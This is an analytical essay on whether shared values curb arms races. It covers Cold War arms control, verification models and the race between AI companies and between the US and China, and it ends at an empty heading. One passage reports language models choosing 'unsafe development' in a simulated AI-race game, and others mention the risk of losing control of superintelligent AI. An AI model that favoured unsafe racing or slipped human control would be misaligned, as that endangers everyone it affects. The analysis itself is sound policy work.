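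But the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, defected in 1992 and described it to the US Congress in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998). He said that Biopreparat had about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities, that more than 60,000 people worked on biological weapons in all, and that they stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of smallpox and plague. Other estimates of the staff start at 25,000, according to *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* in Times Higher Education, and Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole programme.

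In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The truth came out only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. According to FAS, he revealed that the Soviet biological weapons programme was ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied its existence, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but talks on opening Russia's military laboratories to inspectors collapsed a few years later.

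The documents that would explain the Soviet decision are still secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes a large role in it to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who feared that Soviet biology was falling behind. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that Party leaders would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon.

Fear of the United States may also have contributed. Security officers told the programme's scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons, a belief the Americans had encouraged. Even after Nixon's announcement, a double agent kept passing the Soviets false reports of a secret American programme until 1971. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says this campaign may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded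 that the campaign did not affect the decision. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had stopped. A security dilemma was therefore probably not the main cause, though it may have helped supporters of the programme win the argument.

Soviet values alone don't seem to explain the cheating, because the Soviet Union behaved differently when others could see what it was doing. It also broke the ABM Treaty by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. An American satellite spotted the radar in 1983, before it was working, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down. A radar that size is hard to hide, but a factory that makes anthrax can look like one that makes vaccines.

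As far as anyone knows, the United States complied with the biological weapons ban even though the ban had no inspections. This is weak evidence that American values were the reason, because American officials had already decided that biological weapons were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons.

### Why arms control is rare

Inspections might have exposed Biopreparat, but rivals often have good reasons to refuse them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the openness that proves a country is complying can also show an enemy how to attack it. An agreement must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

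Their model can be simplified by ignoring the difference between present and future gains. One country considers arming in secret, at a cost of k. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth G more to the country than being caught and punished. If the attempt fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. The agreement saves the two sides a total of S by sparing them an arms race or a war, so S is the most that the cheat can lose. It loses this if it succeeds, since its new weapons soon become obvious, or if it fails and the other side finds out. Cheating does not pay if

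(λ + (1 − λ)τ) · S ≥ λG − k.

If S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 10%, the chance of detection, τ, must be at least 33%. If better technology raises λ to 20%, τ must be at least 88%.

Now suppose that inspectors who could detect more than 60% of attempts would also learn enough about the country's defences to make an attack tempting. In the first case, the two sides can agree on any level of inspection that would detect between 33% and 60% of attempts. In the second, any inspections strict enough to be acceptable would reveal too much, so the two sides cannot agree.

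This formula has no term for trust or values. Shared values could still help by making new weapons worth less (a lower G) or each side less tempted to misuse what its inspectors learn. But Coe and Vaynman write that if monitoring is good enough, it does not matter whether a rival has aggressive aims.

Iraq shows how the need for secrecy can wreck an agreement even when a country is no longer hiding weapons. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. They wanted to search the palaces where he lived and the office that had hidden his weapons and also ran his personal security. The CIA had reportedly placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

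Friendly countries can have the same problem. In the early 1930s, British officials opposed inspections of their armed forces partly because France would find out how weak they were. Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack, and the French might have stopped relying on that promise.

Negotiators can sometimes find a way to check compliance that reveals fewer secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed a ban on land-based medium-range nuclear missiles. These missiles could evade satellites because they travelled on mobile launchers, so American negotiators asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet officials refused, and the Americans eventually realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own secret factories either. The two sides settled on a narrower system, which included a sensor at a missile factory that could identify banned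 missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals' secrecy was hiding incompetence more than military strength. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987 and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* uses the INF Treaty to argue that political upheaval can help rivals agree. A government that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to negotiate. When the rival's politics become unstable, the government is less sure what to expect, and an agreement with strict inspections becomes worth the risk. In 1987 American officials argued about whether the new Soviet leaders were sincere, while Soviet officials tried to work out what Reagan would do after a scandal and a lost midterm election. Neither side needed to trust the other. But Gorbachev's values were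 closer to Western ones than Khrushchev's or Brezhnev's had been, so the 1963 and 1972 agreements are better evidence of what ideological enemies can agree to.

Coe and Vaynman do expect political systems to make some difference, because an open society has fewer secrets for inspectors to discover by accident. The kind of weapon also matters. Cyber weapons would be much harder to limit than the battleships of the 1920s were, because spies can't count cyber weapons or easily tell them from civilian software.

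### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s. Both are now democracies, but their nuclear cooperation began under military rule, with an agreement signed in May 1980. They had settled a dispute over the Itaipu dam the year before. Both governments had also rejected the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as unfair and resented foreign limits on their access to nuclear technology.

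In November 1983 Argentina's military government announced that it could enrich uranium, which can be a step towards a bomb. It had first sent Brazil's military president, João Figueiredo, a private letter, according to Americas Quarterly (2015). Figueiredo's government welcomed the gesture but still increased its own enrichment efforts.

Argentina returned to civilian rule a month later, and Brazil followed in 1985. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney visited each other's nuclear plants, including some that had been secret. In 1991 their successors created a joint agency to run the inspections.

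Researchers disagree about which period mattered most. *The origins of nuclear cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) draws on interviews with people who negotiated the cooperation in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Nuclear Engineering International goes back further, to a community of nuclear experts that began to form between 1965 and 1980. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* emphasises the "leap of faith" that Alfonsín and Sarney took in trusting each other. A dissertation by Pereira (2017) finds some truth in each view. Military officers dominated the contacts until 1982, civilians gradually took over, and between 1988 and 1991 they ended the remaining mistrust by building permanent institutions.

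The order of events shows that cooperation did not depend on democracy, though joint inspection may have depended on it. Elected presidents had an extra reason to want foreign inspectors, who can help a civilian government monitor its own generals. Brazil's armed forces had been running a secret nuclear programme of their own, and in 1990 President Fernando Collor publicly closed a shaft that they had dug for a bomb test.

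This case is much less useful for judging whether ideological enemies can cooperate. Both military governments were right-wing and anti-communist, and they helped each other hunt down left-wing exiles. They were rivals for influence in South America, but their countries had not fought each other since the 1850s.

### How enemies come to follow the same rules

American and Soviet leaders started with different ideas about how to make nuclear weapons less dangerous. In a 1992 article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler traces the theory of arms control to American scientists and strategists in the late 1950s. Adler calls them an epistemic community, a group of experts who share an understanding of a problem and its solution. They argued that two enemies would both be safer if neither could destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack. Some advised the Kennedy administration, and the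 group also discussed the idea with Soviet scientists at international meetings such as the Pugwash conferences.

When American officials proposed limits on missile defence in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied angrily that defending people was moral. Five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista gives some of the credit to Soviet scientists who had heard the case against missile defence from Americans and repeated it at home. Soviet leaders also had simpler reasons to sign, since their own system worked poorly and the Americans might have built a better one. But those reasons persuaded them only after they stopped thinking of defence as harmless.

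These experts agreed about how a nuclear war might start but not about communism, so they shared beliefs more than values. Experts can also speed up a race. Ovchinnikov had influence with Soviet leaders too, and he used it to promote a biological weapons programme.

Nina Tannenwald describes a stronger norm in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this. The United States did not use one in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, though neither enemy had nuclear weapons. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they needed to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons, which suggests that it was constraining them. Tannenwald thinks public revulsion gradually turned into a belief that civilised countries do not use such weapons.

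Realists reply that deterrence and self-interest explain the same restraint. North Vietnam had two nuclear-armed allies, and the United States could defeat Iraq's army without nuclear weapons. A government might also hold back to avoid encouraging others to use nuclear weapons. In a 2013 study by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, many Americans evidently did not consider nuclear weapons unthinkable. Asked how they would destroy a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory, fewer than a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when conventional weapons would work equally well, but about half did when a nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

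Deterrence is enough to explain why the superpowers never used nuclear weapons on each other. The taboo against using nuclear weapons better explains why they didn't use them in wars against countries that could not retaliate. Most of the evidence for the taboo comes from American records, though, and Soviet leaders may have thought differently. Neither explanation requires the two sides to share political values, and enemies can follow the same norm for different reasons.

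### The agreements that nobody reached

Successful agreements are easier to remember than failed ones. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year worldwide, and winners imposed some of them on losers. Failed attempts include a 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control and Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that the superpowers let each other photograph their territory from the air.

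In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers, much as the 1972 agreement froze missile launchers. Coe and Vaynman think the first attempt failed and the second succeeded because satellites had become good enough to replace inspectors. The Soviet missile buildup was probably just as important. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind, but by 1972 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States.

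Looking only at formal agreements can also hide the effect of shared values. Vaynman points out that monitoring is burdensome, so states that already expect restraint from each other can coordinate informally. Britain and France have no treaty limiting the nuclear missiles they could aim at each other, because neither is worried about them. If friendly states often need no treaty, a list of treaties will make hostile states look more cooperative than they are.

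The nuclear agreements also came late. *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) argues that governments make weak rules for new technologies because they are unsure of the effects and a few countries have most of the capability. By the time they can agree on stronger rules, industries and laws have grown up around the technology and are hard to change. The test ban came 18 years after the first atomic bomb, and the missile limits came 15 years after the first long-range missile. Before either agreement, the superpowers nearly went to war over Cuba. They had time to learn from that crisis because neither had gained a decisive lead, and rivals in a faster race might not have as long.

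## Do AI companies with the same stated aims race less?

The leading American AI companies are a useful test of whether shared values reduce racing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work largely under the same laws, hire from the same pool of researchers, and all say they want to build powerful AI safely for everyone's benefit. None of them fears that another will impose a foreign political system. If shared values were enough to prevent a race, these companies would hardly race each other. But companies have commercial reasons to sound responsible, so they may not really hold the aims they state.

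### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that makes restraint depend on a rival's values. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI said it feared that a race late in AGI's development would leave no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but the promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

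OpenAI itself decides whether the other project shares its values, whether the project is careful enough and how close it is to AGI, so it could easily find a reason to keep competing if it wanted to. In June 2026 Anthropic's Amodei described Anthropic as "very far ahead right now on model quality", but OpenAI has not announced that Anthropic or anyone else meets the conditions.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside for a safer project still stands. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the promise, along with a cap on investors' returns, as a way of giving the company the right incentives. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. In April 2026 its chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which leaves out the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter, including the promise, was still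 on OpenAI's website in June. Altman also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. That is a weaker commitment, since companies can collaborate for a while and then resume the race.

OpenAI came closest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023, but for a different reason. Its board had just dismissed Altman, and it discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of both companies. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder then on the board, described the talks in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He opposed the merger, and the talks soon ended over practical obstacles. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, which he did within a week. A future board that wanted to keep the Charter's promise might not be able to make the staff and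 investors accept it.

### How distrust created more competitors

Several of today's AI companies exist because their founders did not trust an earlier one. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that AI probably couldn't be stopped, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others that December. The email became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit.

In another exhibit, from September 2017, Sutskever and OpenAI's Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could use AGI to become a dictator. They objected that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could let him do the same. Musk left the board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

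Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Amodei told the journalist Emily Chang in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that he left because he thought OpenAI's leaders were dishonest and did not hold the values they claimed. He said their disagreements about safety would not have been enough to make him leave. Sutskever, who had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" in a memo to other directors, left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence.

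People who start a rival company have an obvious reason to say they left on principle, and founders of AI companies can become extremely rich. Altman's email is better evidence than most of these accounts because he wrote it privately, before there was a company to promote. Even so, the accounts are consistent. The founders mostly agreed that AGI should be safe and benefit everyone, an agent-neutral aim, but they disagreed about whom to trust with it, and each concluded that it should be themselves.

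Each new company may have been more careful than the one its founders left, but it also added a competitor to the race. In the basic race model, adding a third team to a two-team race increases the danger as much as raising the enmity between the two teams by half.

Trust between individual leaders seems to help with safety. Amodei says he has known Hassabis for 15 years and trusts him, and that their companies "swap safety ideas all the time". Anthropic also buys computing power from Google. But Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and Amodei does not mention any arrangement in which one slows down for the other. Companies can also cooperate on safety despite distrust between their leaders. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results, although Amodei had left OpenAI because he did not trust its leaders.

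### What they will do if a rival is reckless

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Several allow a company to take fewer precautions if its rivals do.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and announce the decision publicly. It must also judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and must stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommends some precautions to the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant companies took them.

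In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to bind only itself "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic instead promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

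These provisions depend on a rival's actions, not its values. They make sense for a single company, because its restraint achieves little once a reckless competitor has released something just as dangerous. But one careless release could lower standards at several companies, even if all of them would have preferred everyone to be careful.

### Playing at being an AI company

People respond to rivals similarly in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of people play competing AI companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also immediately earned them 2.4 points instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. From the fifth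 round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. But a winner who had been unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. For someone who had been unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Someone who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk.

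The table shows how many points players can expect in the 60% version if each always makes the same choice.

| | B always safe | B always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A always safe** | 59, 59 | 5, 49 |
| **A always unsafe** | 49, 5 | 27, 27 |

This is an assurance game, as is the 90% version, but at 10% unsafe play is better whatever the rival does.

In the comparison the researchers had planned, players were about as unsafe at 90% as at 60%. Each person's willingness to gamble, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the rival's previous move. After a rival had been unsafe, the odds that a player would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high, other things being equal. The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the study's title. Being ahead made players safer in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), but the effect was not significant in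 another (p = 0.11). The researchers found both patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment needs to test them.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and three of Google's Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

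People also differed from each other much more than copies of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play. People's games covered all 11, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns, both of which began with mutual safety. Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people (54%), but its choices depended little on the rival's previous move, which mattered most for people.

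Telling a model to play as a bold executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models also may not have understood the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new position after a move only 22% of the time. The researchers did not give the other seven models this test.

One sentence in the prompt can change a model's play more than switching between Claude, GPT and Gemini does, so the differences between these models shouldn't be read as differences between their makers' values. The human experiment is also weak evidence about values, because participants learned nothing about their rivals' aims and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster with AI could hurt everyone. Researchers could test values more directly by keeping the rules the same but giving the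 prize to charity, with some pairs supporting the same charity and others supporting opposing causes.

### Agreeing that the race is too fast

In September 2026 Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down, and the heads of the other leading American AI companies, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, publicly expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would too. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk did not expect research itself to slow and thought companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That would prevent some misuse, but the companies could still use their unreleased models to build better ones.

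Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. The leader benefits if everyone keeps their current position. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the rules, but it doesn't explain why competitors who were behind agreed. They may have been sincere, or may have seen that they would lose nothing by agreeing.

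Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick decision to admit evaluators fits this account, which requires only that companies want good staff and a good reputation. This kind of competition is less likely to make companies slow down, because a slower company may lose customers as well as its lead. Amodei admits a tension, since being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. By November he was calling for legislation that would include speed limits.

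On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls and outside audits, overseen by a committee of its own board. The companies also wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

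No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The companies did not agree to any limit on speed.

### Why the accord may not slow the race

The economist Li Gan models this situation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three identical companies each choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. They start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. A disaster at any company ruins all three. Otherwise each keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a prize, such as leadership of the market. A company that is a year ahead of two rivals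 who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

In Gan's model, delay makes AI safer because safety research continues in the meantime. The danger from each month adds up to a total, H, and the probability of a disaster is 1 − exp(−H). V is the amount H falls if every company takes one month longer. If a common rule makes them all wait, no company's chance of winning changes. The only drawback is impatience, r, so waiting is worthwhile as long as V is at least r.

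A company that waits alone reduces the danger by only V/N, where N is the number of companies, because the others carry on. It also becomes less likely to win. It will therefore wait only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. These values give a threshold of 0.0825, 33 times as high as under a common rule.

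| | Computing spent on capability research | Months to finish | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies race** | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| **Each counts the danger to the others, but still wants the prize** | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| **A head start no longer helps to win the prize** | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| **A common rule sets the pace** | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan does not discuss values, but the two middle rows suggest how they could matter. A company that cared about harm to others as much as harm to itself would behave roughly as in the second row, and one that did not mind who won would behave roughly as in the third. If the companies fully shared and acted on the aim of benefiting everyone, they would have both attitudes and choose nearly the same pace as under the common rule. If they merely agreed on what a good future looks like, each would still stand to gain the private prize by winning.

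A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize achieves 91% of that reduction if it comes first, but only 39% if companies already count the danger to others. The average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates needs much less temptation to speed up than one that counts all of it.

These figures illustrate how the forces interact rather than measure them. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research and chose κ to produce that split, so the contest's importance is partly an assumption. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction when removed first, 20% when removed second, and 44%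 on average. If the risk is below about 12%, the companies would spend more than half their computing power on research even with no contest. AI researchers' median estimates in surveys are 5 to 10%, but these aren't directly comparable because they are not based on the rapid progress in Gan's scenario.

One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If a single company adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Anthropic tried a mild form of such restraint in 2022, when it finished the first version of its chatbot Claude but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. If one of Gan's three companies dropped out altogether, the risk would fall to 53%. OpenAI's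 Charter promises roughly this, but OpenAI would also help the remaining project, which might speed it up.

In Gan's model, the White House accord does not slow the race because every company still gains just as much from going faster. The accord could make the race safer, but the companies would offset some of the benefit by speeding up. If the audits led every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the companies would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the risk would be 4%. The model leaves out how well auditors could catch specific mistakes, so the accord may do more good than it predicts. Outside evaluators could also check whether companies kept to a speed limit, if there were one.

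Companies could slow down without a common speed limit if they immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable. No company could then get ahead, and in Gan's model all of them would choose the same pace as under a common limit. But real companies publish late and keep their best ideas secret, and foreign rivals would read the findings too. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected to publish less over time for safety and security reasons. Publishing less may keep dangerous knowledge from criminals, but it also gives companies more to gain from getting ahead.

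A voluntary limit on speed would not last in this model, because each company would gain by breaking it. A binding limit would need the government's help, since American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult for this reason. Even companies that agreed completely about the danger might not be allowed to promise each other to slow down.

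## Are a rival's worse values a good reason to race?

American AI leaders who want their industry to slow down usually add that it can't slow down much, because of China. In September 2026 Amodei told CBS News that the hardest dilemma was what to do if American companies held back and China did not, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026). Behind this worry is an argument that democracies must win the race. It needs four claims to be true:

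- The first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain lasting power over the others.
- The winner's values will spread.
- The rival's values are much worse.
- Racing raises the chance of winning by enough to justify the added risk of a disaster.

### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his online series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to squeeze decades of military research into a few years, and compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a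 nuclear power, because the leading country could find enemy submarines and shoot down enemy missiles.

Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with advanced AI could never be removed. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them, but robots programmed to obey would not. He doesn't claim to know that American values are right, but he prefers democracy because it lets people experiment and correct their mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship would not allow.

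Aschenbrenner also thinks winning is the safer course. If America were only two months ahead of China, it would have no time for caution, but with a two-year lead it could stop for six months to make sure it could control its AI. He considers a treaty hopeless in a close race, since a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. But once America was clearly going to win, it could offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and leave China's government alone if China accepted limits on dangerous uses.

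Amodei shares the fear of authoritarian AI but has become more worried about speed. In 2024 he wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that he was still concerned about a race, and that if the US and China were neck and neck, nothing would hold either back. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote in a January 2026 essay (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Anthropic also argued in a policy paper in May that democracies should lead because leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI.

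Amodei's September plan would slow American companies down without letting China overtake them. It calls for limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and for measures against the theft and unauthorised copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that a country races if it makes decisions about AI mainly to speed up its own development so that it reaches AGI before anyone else. By that definition, Amodei is no longer asking America to race, because he wants it to stay ahead mostly by holding China back.

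### Would the first to advanced AI gain lasting power?

Whether a lead brings lasting power depends on its size. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI improves in 30 steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A country that falls behind can also steal the leader's models, train its own on their outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. America leads by about half a year, far short of the two years that Aschenbrenner wanted.

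A short lead could still be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Drexel (2026), a researcher at the Hudson Institute, doubted that AI would do so in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, writing in June that even many optimistic researchers were becoming sceptical. But by September Amodei was reporting that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. That makes a decisive lead more plausible than it looked in June.

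If AI could bring decisive power, racing to build it would also be more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI would bring such power only if it improved very fast, because slower improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. But that is when developers would have the least time to learn to control it. An AI able to defeat any army would also be the worst kind to lose control of. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a similar point about Amodei, asking why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became so powerful that factories, energy and alliances no longer mattered.

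A government that saw its rival approaching such power might attack first. Katzke and Futerman think America would face this danger unless China could keep up by spying, in which case racing would gain America little. Rendall and colleagues, however, find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over computer research that looks harmless, though they think war would become more likely if one side's AI was visibly improving itself.

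### Would the winner's values spread?

Drexel describes three ways competition between America and China could decide whose values AI spreads. In the most familiar, which he calls breakaway dominance, a country gets far ahead in AI and becomes much more powerful, and other countries adopt its ways, much as British law and language spread after the Industrial Revolution. Drexel thinks a large enough lead is unlikely because Chinese companies are only months behind. He adds that many of the atomic bomb's developers expected the American monopoly on nuclear weapons to last, but it ended within four years.

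AI products can also spread the values they carry, which Drexel calls encoded values. Chinese chatbots have to follow the Party's line on history, and Chinese companies sell other countries "smart city" systems with surveillance built in. A government in Africa or South-East Asia may choose these products because they are cheap, even if American ones are slightly better. Drexel worries that Americans could win the race for the best model and still see cheap authoritarian AI spread around the world.

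But those who adopt a technology can change it to suit their own values. Drexel says American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, yet the Chinese government turned it into a tool for censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies. In the other direction, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's open R1 model in February 2025 to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid.

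Drexel's remaining account is about control regimes, the rules and institutions that powerful countries build over time. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency and made America look like the responsible superpower. Drexel thinks the country that proposes workable rules for AI will gain in the same way, and that America, with its many allies, is better placed to do so than China.

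A lead of a few months would matter a great deal for breakaway dominance but much less for encoded values or control regimes. Anthropic is probably right that a leading country has more influence over the rules. But the American government could also spread its values by helping poorer countries buy American AI, or by proposing rules that others would accept, and neither requires developing the most advanced models faster.

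### How much worse are the rival's values?

The Chinese government's record gives people good reason not to want to live under it. Aschenbrenner cites the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, and a censorship system that reaches into private messages. But he admits he does not know what Chinese leaders would do with superintelligence, and that they might leave other countries alone.

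To justify racing, a Chinese victory would have to be worse than an American one and also bad compared with an AI disaster, which might kill everyone. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. In the race models' terms, Compton put enmity (e) below 1 even for Nazi Germany. Aschenbrenner's fear of a permanent dictatorship is the best argument for a high e, because the harm would never end.

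Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate a country's self-interest in winning from the moral claim that it should win. American profits and rank count towards self-interest but not towards the moral claim. Someone in Brazil gets neither, so for them an American victory is better only if America would use its power much less harmfully than China would. Americans who call the race a defence of freedom may therefore be overstating the moral case if part of what they fear losing is profit and rank.

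Winning the race could also make the winning country less democratic. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled an American superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would have as large an advantage over other Americans as America had over China. A race would make this worse because it rewards speed and secrecy, which leave little room for public oversight. Axios reports that Amodei, in his January essay, named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, a view he called "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive. Aschenbrenner values democracy for its ability to correct mistakes, and a victory that gave a few people so much power could destroy that ability.

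### Is racing worth the added risk?

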